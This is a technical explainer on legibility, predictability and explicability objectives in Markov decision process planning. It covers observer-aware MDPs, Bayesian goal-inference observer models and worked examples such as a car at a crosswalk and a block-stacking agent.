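# Legibility and predictability objectives in Markov decision process planning

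## Planning while being watched: the basic ideas

Legibility, predictability and explicability describe how behaviour appears to someone watching an agent, which may be a robot, a driverless car or any other system that chooses actions. Behaviour is legible if the observer can work out the agent's goal easily and early, predictable if the observer can guess what the agent will do next, and explicable if it fits what the observer expects of a purposeful agent. Researchers in robotics and automated planning have tried to write these properties into the agent's objective, so that it earns reward for how its actions look to a person as well as for finishing its task. Much of this work uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions whose outcomes are partly random.

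A driverless car approaches a crosswalk as a pedestrian approaches from the side. The car would save time by keeping its speed up and braking late. It will stop either way, but the pedestrian cannot know that and may well feel unsafe. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) uses this example to motivate a planner that brakes earlier than necessary so that the pedestrian can infer that the car will stop.

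An ordinary planner has no reason to choose that behaviour, because its objective does not reward it. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics Through Entropy Rate Minimization* argues that agents that learn by trial and error similarly have no incentive to follow predictable paths, and that training often pushes them to randomise their actions to explore. The paper's remedy is to add a second term to the task reward. This observer term rewards the planner according to what it assumes the observer believes or predicts, and a weight λ sets how much the term counts.

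### The Markov decision process

Miura and Zilberstein modeled the crosswalk as a small simulated MDP, which illustrates the parts of the general model. A *state* describes the situation at one moment: the car's position along its path (0 to 30), its speed (0 to 4) and the pedestrian's position (0 to 10). The *actions* are changes of speed between −2 and +2. The *transition function* T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Outcomes are uncertain here because the pedestrian moves forward with probability 0.9 at each time step and otherwise stays put. The *reward function* R(s, a, s′) gives the immediate payoff, which is −1 for a time step at speed 2 or 3, −5 at any other speed, and −1000 for a collision. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

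A *policy* π is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its *value* in state s is the expected sum of rewards from s onward when the agent follows π. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later: a reward t steps away counts γ^t times its face value, so with γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and V\* denotes that value. The *Q-value* Q\*(s, a) is the expected total reward of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation ties these quantities together:

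$$V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a), \qquad Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\bigr].$$

The value of a state is the Q-value of its best action. The Q-value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Value iteration starts from a guess at V\* and repeatedly applies the right-hand side until the values nearly stop changing. The agent then acts optimally, or very nearly so, by picking the action with the highest Q-value. Planners in this field also commonly model the observer as expecting actions with higher Q-values to be more likely.

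### Reaching a goal without discounting

Many tasks end when the agent reaches a final state, and for these it is more natural to count the total cost of getting there than to discount it. Setting γ = 1 does this, but the sum of rewards may then fail to converge. The theory of such *stochastic shortest path* problems therefore relies on a *proper policy*, which reaches a final state with probability 1 from every starting state. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis developed this theory for step costs of either sign in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*.

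*How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (Lepers, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a two-state world. In the starting state, the agent has two actions. The first leaves it where it is, and the second takes it to the final state with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it where it is. A policy that always picks the second action is proper, because the chance that the agent has not reached the final state after n tries is 0.9^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. If each step gives a reward of −1, the value V of this policy satisfies V = −1 + 0.9V, so V = −10, which means the agent needs ten tries on average. A policy that always picks the first action never reaches the final state, so its value is minus infinity.

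The undiscounted problem is well behaved if at least one proper policy exists and every policy that might never reach the goal has a value of minus infinity from some state. A negative reward on every step before the goal guarantees the second condition, but adding rewards that depend on an observer can violate it. For example, if the agent is rewarded only when an observer correctly guesses where it will be next, standing still forever may earn a perfect score, and the best policy never finishes the task. Discounted problems avoid this difficulty, and can be read as goal-reaching problems in which the process has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at every step.

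### Three properties in one office

The three properties address different gaps in the observer's knowledge. Legible behaviour reveals *what* the agent is trying to achieve. Predictable behaviour lets the observer anticipate *how* the agent will do it, which matters to someone who shares a workspace with a robot and has to plan around its movements. Explicable behaviour doesn't surprise the observer, because she can explain it with what she already believes about the agent, even if several explanations fit.

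Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, used a single grid to show how these aims differ. A robot office assistant can move only down, left or right, and may not enter a cell twice. The floor manager watching it thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail. The robot is delivering coffee.

One route begins along a stretch shared by the best coffee route and the best mail route. It is explicable because nothing about it is odd, but the manager cannot yet tell which errand the robot is on. A second route is just as good for coffee but starts in a direction that makes little sense for mail, so it is both explicable and legible. A third takes the robot to a spot from which only one path remains, whichever errand it is on. This route is predictable because the manager can now forecast every remaining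 move, but she has learned nothing about the errand because the path is equally poor for both.

The robot can also take a long detour after which it can no longer reach the mail, because it cannot move up. If coffee and mail are the only possible goals, this detour is the most legible route on the grid, but it is a very inefficient way to fetch coffee. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, the earlier version of this work, that someone who sees the first five steps might wonder whether the robot is going to empty the trash or is on some errand she has not thought of. Whether the detour counts as legible therefore depends on whether the planner allows the observer to doubt her own list of goals. Because the grid is an illustration and not an experiment, it shows that the properties can recommend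 different paths but not how often they do so in practice.

### From robot arms to plans

Roboticists had tended to assume that a robot which moves as people expect will also be easy to read. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated the two properties, and their experiments supported the prediction that they can conflict. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a fuller account based on two opposite inferences. Motion is legible if an observer who sees part of it can infer the goal quickly and confidently. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. In their handwriting analogy, people make some effort to write legibly for a reader but use their usual scrawl in a diary, where a friend would expect it.

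Their standard case is a robot hand that reaches for one of two objects standing side by side. To model the observer, they assume that she expects efficient motion, where a cost function C (the length of the path, say) defines efficiency. The most predictable trajectory is then the one with the lowest cost, normally a direct reach. For the goal they use Bayes' rule,

$$P(G\mid \xi)\propto P(\xi\mid G)\,P(G),$$

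where ξ is the part of the trajectory seen so far, G is a candidate goal and P(G) is how likely the observer thought that goal beforehand. P(ξ | G) is the share of all trajectories to G that begin with ξ, once each trajectory has been weighted by exp(−C) so that costly ones count for exponentially less. The opening of a direct reach is a reasonable way to start towards either object, so the observer stays undecided. If the hand swings out to the right, it has taken a wasteful route to the object on the left, and the probability shifts to the one on the right. Exaggeration of this kind makes the motion more legible at the price of making it less expected.

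In the user studies that Dragan and Srinivasa report, a robot often had to move somewhat unpredictably to convey its goal, but beyond a threshold the unpredictability confused people and lowered their confidence in what the robot was doing. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore kept the optimiser within a bounded distance of the expected motion.

Recent papers still use this model of goal inference. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) begins with the same use of Bayes' rule, then turns to legible policies for teams of agents. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) measures a plan's legibility by how closely the goals an observer infers from it match the true goal.

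By the late 2010s, researchers in task planning, where the agent chooses among discrete actions such as fetching or stacking, were using "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019), in *Explicability?*, proposed a taxonomy based on how the agent's actions so far could continue in the observer's version of the planning problem, which may differ from the agent's. A plan is explicable if it has a continuation that the observer would expect, for example one that is optimal in her version. It is predictable if few continuations remain, and legible if few goals remain. Explicability and predictability thus assume that the observer knows the goal, or at least thinks she does, while legibility assumes that she is initially uncertain about it.

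Their gridworld drawings show that a plan can be predictable without being explicable, and vice versa. A robot whose arm sticks out may take a detour to avoid hitting a wall. The detour is inexplicable to an observer who has not thought about the arm, but it is predictable after the first move because there is only one way to complete it. When a goal has several equally short routes, each is explicable, but the observer cannot tell which one the robot will take until it commits to one.

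### What chance changes

In the taxonomy, a plan is a sequence of actions, and executing it from a given state always leads to the same result. This describes a robot arm in free space reasonably well, but it poorly describes a car near a pedestrian or a robot whose wheels slip.

The difficulty arises even in toy problems. Miura and Zilberstein also use a maze in which each move can veer left or right, each with probability 0.15. If a planner draws a legible ten-move route through open floor, the agent will follow it exactly with probability 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. The agent can choose a policy, but this determines only how probable each trajectory is. The policy also has to cover cases in which a slip has carried the agent towards the wrong goal and the observer may have begun to believe that the agent is heading there.

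When outcomes are uncertain, counting the goals or continuations that remain possible helps little, because nearly all of them remain possible after a few actions have gone wrong, and they differ only in probability. A formulation for this setting needs a belief, which is a probability distribution over what the observer is unsure of, and a way to update it that accounts for chance. Miura and Zilberstein introduced such a formulation, the observer-aware MDP (OAMDP), in which the reward can depend on the belief that the planner assumes the observer holds. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends the OAMDP to observers who see only some of what the agent does.

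Predictability needed a larger change than legibility. Earlier definitions were based on whether the observer could guess the rest of the trajectory, but when actions have random outcomes, even someone who knows the policy perfectly will usually guess wrong. Each possible trajectory can be treated as a separate hypothesis, but the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the task's length. Lepers and colleagues therefore have the observer predict one step at a time, either the next action or the next state.

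These models assume that the observer watches the agent but does not react to it. Real pedestrians do react to cars, and Miura and Zilberstein concede that the assumption is not strictly true. They defend it for planning purposes by arguing that the car has to adapt to the pedestrian, not the other way round.

Adding an observer term to the reward can reduce task performance. In the crosswalk model, the reward is four points lower for each time step at speed 0 or 1 than for a step at cruising speed. When the reward depends only on the pedestrian's belief that the car is aware of her, the best policy is to brake immediately and continue until the car stops. A usable policy must fall between that and ordinary driving, at a point determined by λ.

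Legible behaviour can mislead when the observer model, the planner's assumption about how a watcher turns behaviour into beliefs, is wrong. In Miura and Zilberstein's second version of the crosswalk example, the pedestrian is unsure whether the crossing is close to her or far enough away that the car need not slow down. If it is far away, the most legible policy is to speed up, since a car that would soon have to stop for her gains little by accelerating. But a pedestrian who is instead wondering whether the car has detected her might conclude from the same acceleration that it has not.

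## How the planner models what the observer believes

At every step, an observer term depends on how probable the observer currently thinks it is that the car will stop, or that the robot is fetching coffee. The planner computes this probability from its observer model. The observer-aware MDP makes that model an explicit part of the planning problem, so a designer can replace it without changing the rest of the problem.

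### The observer-aware MDP

Miura and Zilberstein define an OAMDP as a tuple

$$\langle \mathcal S,\ \mathcal A,\ T,\ \gamma,\ s_0,\ \Theta,\ \mathcal B,\ R\rangle .$$

The first five parts come from the ordinary MDP: the states, the actions, the transition function, the discount factor and an initial state. Θ is a finite set of *types*, the fixed hidden features that the agent might have. The agent knows its type, but the observer does not. In most examples a type is a goal, but it can also be an ability. In one block-stacking task, for instance, the observer does not know whether the agent can handle an oddly shaped block.

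The observer model 𝓑 is a function that takes a *history*, the record s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_t of all states and actions so far, and returns a belief, which here is a probability for each type. The planner can therefore compute the assumed belief exactly from the history. The definition does not require the belief to be sensible, so 𝓑 could describe an observer who attends only to the latest move.

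The reward R(s, a, b) depends on the state, the action and the observer's belief b. Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, write it as a weighted average of the task reward and the observer term. If λ is the weight of the observer term (they attach the letter to the task part instead), this is

$$R(s,a,b)=(1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{task}}(s,a)+\lambda\,R_{\text{obs}}(b).$$

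When the reward depends on the observer's beliefs, two agents in the same cell can earn different rewards because their routes there led the observer to different beliefs. The next state still depends only on the current state and action, but the reward depends on the past. A policy based only on the current state may therefore be too crude.

An arbitrary 𝓑 would be unmanageable, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Miura and Zilberstein therefore concentrate on observers who revise their belief one step at a time by Bayes' rule:

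$$b_{t+1}(\theta)\ \propto\ \hat P(s_{t+1},a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\;b_t(\theta).$$

Here P̂ is the observer's assumed estimate of the probability that an agent of type θ would take action a_t and land in s_{t+1}. The hat indicates that this estimate may differ from how the agent really behaves. With this restriction, the planner can track only the current state and the current belief instead of the whole history.

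### From Q-values to beliefs

Miura and Zilberstein take the formula's P̂ from *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), a study in cognitive psychology. It proposes that people infer goals by planning in reverse, working out which goal would have made the observed actions a reasonable choice.

The planner begins by solving one MDP for each type, as if the agent were of that type and nobody were watching. This gives a set of Q-values Q\*_θ(s, a) per type. It turns each set into a softmax policy,

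$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\,Q^*_\theta(s,a)\bigr)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\bigl(\beta\,Q^*_\theta(s,a')\bigr)},$$

in which the rationality parameter β sets how strongly the observer expects good actions. Then it applies Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta)=\frac{T_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,b_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}T_{\theta'}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,\pi_{\theta'}(a_t\mid s_t)\,b_t(\theta')}.$$

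Miura and Zilberstein note that if the transition probabilities are the same for every type, they cancel in the belief update. An observer who has seen the agent's action therefore learns nothing more about its type from the resulting state.

For example, an agent may be heading for goal A or goal B, which the observer considers equally likely. It can go straight, left or right. Going straight is the best move for either goal because the best routes to A and B share their first stretch. Going left is slightly wasteful for A and very wasteful for B, and going right is the reverse. The numbers below use β = 1.

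| Action | Q under A | exp(Q) under A | Probability under A | Q under B | exp(Q) under B | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −4 | 0.0183 | 0.71 | −4 | 0.0183 | 0.71 |
| Left | −5 | 0.0067 | 0.26 | −7 | 0.0009 | 0.04 |
| Right | −7 | 0.0009 | 0.04 | −5 | 0.0067 | 0.26 |

Each probability is the exponential divided by the sum of its column, which is 0.0260 for both goals. Suppose the agent goes left. Keeping one more decimal place, the observer's new belief in A is

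$$\frac{0.259\times 0.5}{0.259\times 0.5+0.035\times 0.5}=0.88.$$

If the agent goes straight, which is the best move for the task, the two likelihoods are equal and the observer's belief stays at 0.50. A move that earns one point less task reward makes the observer nearly certain.

The update is easier to follow using the odds of A against B, which start at 1. Going left multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods, which in this symmetric example is exp(β × (−5 − (−7))) = e² ≈ 7.4. Odds of 7.4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.88. An action is therefore informative when it is much worse for one goal than for another. A second left move with the same Q-values would multiply the odds by 7.4 again and raise the probability of A to 0.98.

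A smaller β describes an observer who expects more mistakes and so infers less from each move. After one left move, the belief in A would be 0.73 with β = 0.5 and 0.98 with β = 2. With β = 0, the observer expects random behaviour and learns nothing from the moves.

Because β multiplies the Q-values, its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Miura and Zilberstein use β = 1 in their maze and block-stacking problems but 0.25 for the car at the crosswalk, where the Q-values differ by much more. In their work on partly hidden agents, Lepers and colleagues set the temperature τ = 1/β to 0.01. Each move in their mazes carries a penalty of only 0.01, so their observer is about as tolerant of a wasted step as an observer with β = 1 when the penalty is 1. If the penalty were 1 in their mazes too, the same temperature would describe an observer who expects near-perfect choices.

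### Hidden actions and spoken messages

An observer often sees where the agent ends up but not what it was trying to do. A robot that drifts left may have steered left or may have slipped. In that case the update adds up the probabilities of all the actions that could have produced the observed state:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta)\ \propto\ b_t(\theta)\sum_{a}T_\theta(s_t,a,s_{t+1})\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t).$$

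Suppose that in the example a left move reaches the left-hand cell with probability 0.7, a straight move slips into it with probability 0.15, and a right move never ends there. An observer who sees the agent in that cell gives this outcome a probability of 0.7 × 0.259 + 0.15 × 0.705 = 0.287 under A and 0.130 under B. Her belief in A rises to 0.69, compared with 0.88 if she had seen the left move itself, because the agent could also have slipped there from a straight move, which is equally likely under both goals. Miura and Zilberstein use this version in their maze experiments.

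Explicit messages add one more factor to the observer's belief update. In the 2024 paper, Miura and Zilberstein let the agent send a message with each action. The observer assumes that the agent sends a true message with some probability, a false one with a smaller probability, and otherwise none. In their maze with five goals, the agent first walks north-east, which lowers the observer's belief in two goals but does not distinguish between the other three. It then signals "green", which lowers the belief in one of the three, and "square", which lowers the belief in another. Signaling "green" before the walk would have been less useful, because one of the two goals that the walk makes unlikely is also green.

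### Do people infer goals this way?

Baker and colleagues tested their account on 16 people, who watched a dot move through simple mazes with three lettered goals. Each of the 99 clips paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. The researchers then compared the average ratings with the beliefs that several versions of the model computed.

The version with one fixed goal, which an OAMDP with fixed types uses, had a correlation of 0.82 with the ratings. The correlation was 0.97 for a version in which the agent may change its goal along the way, and 0.96 for a rule of thumb based only on the dot's latest move.

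These differences come mostly from a small group of clips. In some of them, the dot went around a wall even though a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to B. People then thought A was about twice as likely as B. When the dot turned towards B, they switched to B at once, whereas the fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely because of the earlier evidence. For most clips, the results from all the models were similar.

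In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. The fixed-goal model did much worse, at 0.57 against 0.95 for the model with changing goals. In a third experiment, on predicting future movements, a model that allowed for an intermediate stop on the way to the goal fitted best.

Baker and colleagues also fitted β to the ratings. In the first experiment, the best value was 0.5 for the fixed-goal model and 2.0 for the changing-goal model. Under the fixed-goal model, a detour can only be a mistake, so the best fit has a low β, meaning that the observer expects many mistakes. In the second experiment, the best value for the changing-goal model was 0.5 instead of 2.0. It would therefore be unwise to treat β as a constant of human psychology that can be measured once and reused.

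This evidence supports inverse planning in general more strongly than it supports the fixed-goal version that most OAMDP work uses. That version fits people's judgments least well when the agent leaves the shortest path, which a legible agent does deliberately. However, the clips it fit poorly were ones in which the dot appeared to reverse its intentions, and a legible agent has good reason to avoid giving that impression.

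### Beliefs from plan costs

Several methods compute 𝓑 by comparing the costs of whole plans instead of using Q-values. This suits problems where actions have deterministic outcomes and a fast planner is available. *Generating Legible Motion*, by Dragan and Srinivasa, models an observer who, for each goal, compares the best trajectory overall with the best one that passes through the robot's current position.

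Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, judge how likely a goal is by comparing the cost of reaching it with a plan that complies with the observed actions to the cost of reaching it with one that does not. If the cost of complying is much higher, the goal is unlikely. This takes two calls to an unmodified planner for each goal.

*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* divides the cost of the best plan for a goal by the cost of the best plan for that goal that contains the observed actions. This ratio is 1 if the observed actions add no cost and falls towards 0 as they add more. The likelihood of the observations given the goal is proportional to exp(ratio/τ).

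If we treat the Q-values in the running example as plan costs, going left gives a ratio of 4/5 = 0.80 for A and 4/7 = 0.57 for B. The belief in A rises only to 0.56 with τ = 1, but to 0.91 with τ = 0.1. Because the ratio always lies between 0 and 1, a temperature chosen for one kind of observer cannot be used for the other without adjustment.

The two observer models also treat detours differently. If every cost in the problem doubles, the ratio observer's belief does not change, but the softmax observer becomes much more confident unless β is halved. A one-step detour changes the ratio much less when the best plan costs 40 than when it costs 4. Whether people judge a detour by its absolute cost or as a share of the whole journey is an empirical question.

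The same paper distinguishes the task model the robot plans with from the one the observer uses to interpret the robot. The robot has to estimate the observer's model, and it measures legibility in that model. This works only if each of the robot's plans has exactly one valid counterpart in the observer's model, which the paper assumes. In an OAMDP, the transitions and rewards that the observer attributes to each type can also differ from the real ones.

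### Why this is not an ordinary POMDP

The standard model for planning with beliefs is the *partially observable* MDP (POMDP). The agent in a POMDP cannot see the state, so it keeps a probability distribution over the possible states and updates it from imperfect observations. It needs this belief to predict what it is likely to observe next. An OAMDP also tracks a belief, but the belief is the observer's. In the running example, the agent knows that it is going to A. The 0.88 is the observer's belief, and it does not affect where the agent's next move leads.

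Miura and Zilberstein show why the problem cannot be made into a POMDP by treating the goal as a hidden part of the state and the agent's visible move as the observation. For Bayes' rule to produce 0.88, the observation "went left" must have probability 0.26 under A and 0.04 under B. But a POMDP defines the probability of an observation *given the action just taken*. Once the agent has gone left, "went left" is certain under both goals, so observing it would not change the observer's belief. The observer learns from the move because she did not know in advance what it would be, whereas a POMDP's observation probabilities assume the action is already known, as it is to the agent.

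The rewards also differ. A POMDP normally rewards the agent for the true state of the world, so the expected reward is a linear function of the belief, and standard POMDP solvers rely on this linearity. The reward in an OAMDP can be any function of the observer's belief, such as the negative distance between that belief and the truth. Some extended POMDPs reward an agent for what it believes, to encourage it to gather information, but they use the agent's own belief rather than an observer's.

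### Five assumptions about the observer

The OAMDP does fit inside a broader model, the *interactive* POMDP, which describes agents that reason about each other. Each agent holds a belief about the physical state and about the other agents' models: what they can observe, what they have observed so far and how they respond to it. Those agents may be modelling the first one in turn, which makes such problems extremely hard to solve. Miura and Zilberstein prove that an interactive POMDP reduces to an OAMDP under five assumptions:

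1. The observer is passive. Her only action is to do nothing.
2. The agent knows the observer's model, meaning what she can observe and how she interprets it.
3. The observer sees every state and every action of the agent.
4. The agent sees every state.
5. The reward depends on the observer only through the belief that 𝓑 assigns to her.

When the observer is passive, only the agent's action affects the next state. Both parties see everything, so the observer's history is the same as the public record. The agent also knows how the observer interprets that record, so it can compute her belief exactly at every step instead of estimating it.

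The assumption of a known observer model is the most demanding in practice, because it covers β, the list of types and the prior belief, any of which may be wrong. The assumption of a passive observer has a subtler drawback. An OAMDP agent receives its observer reward even when nobody has a use for the information, whereas an agent in a full multi-agent model can recognize that being legible would not help the other party and avoid the effort.

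The usual choice of 𝓑 also simplifies by assuming that the observer expects an agent that pursues its task regardless of who is watching. The agent she sees is choosing its actions to influence her beliefs, so none of the types she considers describes it exactly. This mismatch is fairly harmless when the agent wants her to reach the right conclusion. But if the agent wants to deceive her and she suspects this, she may take a left move as a sign of B. Miura and Zilberstein point out that 𝓑 could include this kind of second-guessing, but the softmax observer leaves it out.

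### Observers who see only part of the scene

People rarely see everything a robot does. It goes behind shelves, or into the next room. The partially observable OAMDP (PO-OAMDP) of Lepers and colleagues drops the assumption that the observer sees every state and action. Its full definition is

$$\langle \mathcal S,\ s_0,\ \mathcal A,\ T,\ \gamma,\ \mathcal S_f,\ \Psi,\ \Omega,\ O,\ \mathcal B,\ R,\ \varphi\rangle .$$

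𝓢_f is the set of final states. Ω is the set of observations that the observer may receive, which can include seeing nothing, and O(a, s′, o) is the probability that she receives observation o when action a leads to state s′. Ψ is the set of possible values of a *target variable*, which is what the observer wants to know, and φ(s, a, s′) gives its value at each step. The target can be the agent's goal, the next action, or the next state, so the same model also covers predictability. The reward may depend on the observer's belief about the target before and after the step.

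The function 𝓑 now maps the sequence of observations to a belief over *states*, where a state includes the hidden goal as well as the agent's position. One MDP therefore replaces the separate MDPs for each type. The planner solves it with the reward that the observer supposes the agent to have, and derives a softmax policy π_obs as before. The observer then faces a standard problem, that of tracking a hidden process which moves by known probabilities. After each observation o she revises her belief by

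$$b_{t+1}(s')\ \propto\ \sum_{a}O(a,s',o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,\pi_{\text{obs}}(a\mid s)\,b_t(s).$$

The inner sum predicts where the agent could be now, given where it might have been and what it would probably have done. The factor O lowers the weight of predictions that fit badly with what the observer has just seen, sometimes to zero. Rescaling makes the results add up to 1.

In the running example, suppose that moves always succeed and the observer can see only the cell on the right. The agent moves, and the observer sees nothing.

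| Goal and position | Predicted probability | After seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A, straight ahead | 0.353 | 0.414 |
| A, left | 0.130 | 0.152 |
| A, right | 0.018 | 0 |
| B, straight ahead | 0.353 | 0.414 |
| B, left | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| B, right | 0.130 | 0 |

The rows for A now add up to 0.57. An agent bound for B would have been more likely to appear on the right, so not seeing it there is mild evidence for A. The observer needs to track goals and positions together so that she can correct her belief about the goal if she later learns where the agent went. If it went left, her belief in A should rise to 0.88, and if it went straight, her belief should return to 0.50.

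To get from the state belief to a belief about the target, the planner adds up the probabilities of all the transitions that give the target a particular value:

$$b_\Psi(\psi)=\sum_{s,a,s'}\mathbf 1[\varphi(s,a,s')=\psi]\;T(s,a,s')\,\pi_{\text{obs}}(a\mid s)\,b(s).$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

In the mazes that Lepers and colleagues simulated, the agent used its absences to inform the observer. One small grid had three goals and a single row that the observer could see, which the agent had to cross. An agent heading for the middle goal would probably have entered that row at its central cell. The agent was heading for a different goal and stayed out of sight for that step, so the observer's belief in the middle goal fell even though she had seen nothing.

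This requires the agent to know what the observer has and has not seen. Lepers and colleagues assume the agent knows this, which is realistic when visibility depends only on the agent's position, but less realistic when the observer might look away.

They also prove that any OAMDP with the softmax observer can be rewritten as a PO-OAMDP with the same optimal behaviour. The proof moves the type into the state and adds a type that stands for the agent as it really is. The observer assigns this added type zero probability from the start, so she never considers it. In their construction she observes states but not actions, which matches the hidden-action update. Including the action in each observation would cover the case where she also sees actions.

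Unlike a type in an OAMDP, the target in a PO-OAMDP can change over time. A planner could therefore assume an observer who allows for a change of goal partway. A model of this kind matched people's ratings best in the first two experiments of Baker and colleagues. Lepers and colleagues mention legibility with changing goals as a use of their framework, but the goal stays fixed in their legibility experiments.

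## Rewards for showing the goal (legibility)

Once a planner can compute what the observer believes, it needs a score for that belief. For legibility, the usual score is the distance between the belief and certainty about the agent's true goal, with a minus sign in front. Write θ\* for the true type and b\* for the belief that gives θ\* a probability of 1 and every other type a probability of 0. The observer term is then

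$$R_{\text{obs}}(b)=-\operatorname{dist}(b,b^*).$$

It is zero when the observer is certain and right, and negative otherwise. Planners mostly use one of two distances, the Euclidean distance or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\operatorname{dist}_{E}(b,b^*)=\sqrt{\sum_\theta \bigl(b(\theta)-b^*(\theta)\bigr)^2},\qquad D_{KL}(b^*\,\|\,b)=\sum_\theta b^*(\theta)\log\frac{b^*(\theta)}{b(\theta)}=-\log b(\theta^*).$$

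The KL sum shrinks to a single logarithm because b\* puts all its weight on one type. In the running example, the agent is bound for A and the observer starts undecided between A and B. One observed move with β = 1 gives these values (with natural logarithms):

| Action | Belief in A | Euclidean distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Left | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
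| Right | 0.12 | 1.25 | 2.13 |

Going straight leaves both probabilities off by 0.50, so the Euclidean distance is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71. Going left leaves them off by 0.12, which gives a distance of 0.17.

The two distances differ most when the observer is confidently wrong. With two goals, the Euclidean distance is at most 1.41, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit and reaches 4.6 when the belief in the true goal falls to 0.01. A planner that uses KL therefore puts more weight on avoiding badly misleading moves. With three or more goals, the Euclidean distance also depends on how the observer spreads her remaining belief. If she gives the true goal a probability of 0.5, the Euclidean distance is 0.71 when a single rival gets the other half and 0.61 when two rivals share it equally. The KL divergence is 0.69 in both cases.

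Because the agent receives the observer term at every step, it does better to inform the observer early. Suppose it makes three moves, one to the left and two that give her no information. The total Euclidean penalty is 3 × 0.17 = 0.51 if it goes left first and 0.71 + 0.71 + 0.17 = 1.59 if it goes left last.

### The legible MDP

Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, built a planning problem around this reward. Their *legible MDP* is a forerunner of the OAMDP. Each of its states is a pair ⟨s, b⟩ of a physical state and an observer's belief. When the agent acts, the physical state changes with the ordinary transition probabilities, and the belief changes by Bayes' rule with the softmax observer:

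$$T^L(\langle s,b\rangle,a,\langle s',b'\rangle)=\begin{cases}T_{\theta^*}(s,a,s') & \text{if } b' \text{ is the Bayes update of } b,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward for the step is −dist(b′, b\*). The first state pairs the agent's starting position with the observer's prior belief. The task reward affects this reward only through the Q-values that the observer uses to draw her conclusions.

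Miura and Zilberstein point out that the best policy depends on the observer's current belief, so the state must include that belief. Suppose an agent heading for goal A has two equally good moves. The first is a poor move for reaching B but a good one for reaching C, and the second is the reverse. If the observer has already ruled out C, the agent should make the first move, because it is evidence against B, the only remaining alternative. If she has ruled out B, the agent should make the second. The agent is in the same cell in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the cell will choose the wrong move in one of them.

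### Blocks, a maze and a crosswalk

In one of their examples, an agent has to stack four lettered blocks so that they spell ARMS. The observer knows that the word is either ARMS or RAMS. Every action costs 1. Picking up a block always works, but putting one down fails with probability 0.1, in which case the block falls on the table.

The quickest way to spell ARMS starts by taking block S off the block beneath it. The quickest way to spell RAMS can start the same way, so the observer can't tell from this move which word the agent is spelling. The most legible policy instead starts by putting R on top of A, which means RAMS would take more actions to complete. With β = 1, each extra action that a move forces on an agent spelling RAMS makes that agent about 2.7 times less likely to choose it, compared with its best move. The observer therefore assigns ARMS a higher probability before the agent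 has touched S.

A move can be legible without looking sensible for any goal. In the maze that Miura and Zilberstein used in 2021, an agent heading for A first detours south. Under the softmax observer model, this move has a probability of about 0.08 if the goal is A and 0.05 if it is B. The move is unlikely for either goal, but it is still evidence for A.

The car at the crosswalk has to show that it has noticed the pedestrian. Its two types, *Aware* and *NotAware*, differ only in that a NotAware car plans as if there were no penalty of 1000 for a collision. A collision happens if the car is between positions 17 and 21 on its path while the pedestrian is between positions 4 and 8 on hers. If both start at position 0 and the car cruises at speed 3, after six steps the car will be at 18 and the pedestrian at about 5, so they will collide.

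A NotAware car gains nothing by slowing below speed 2 and loses four extra points for each step it does so. With β = 0.25, the loss from one such step makes braking e^(0.25 × 4) ≈ 2.7 times less likely than cruising. An Aware car has to lose some time before the crossing anyway, so it gives up less by braking early. Braking is therefore evidence for Aware from the first step, so the purely legible car brakes at once. In the second version of the example, speeding up is the informative action, and the types are *Close* and *Far*. Under Far, a collision can happen only if the pedestrian is between positions 7 and 10.

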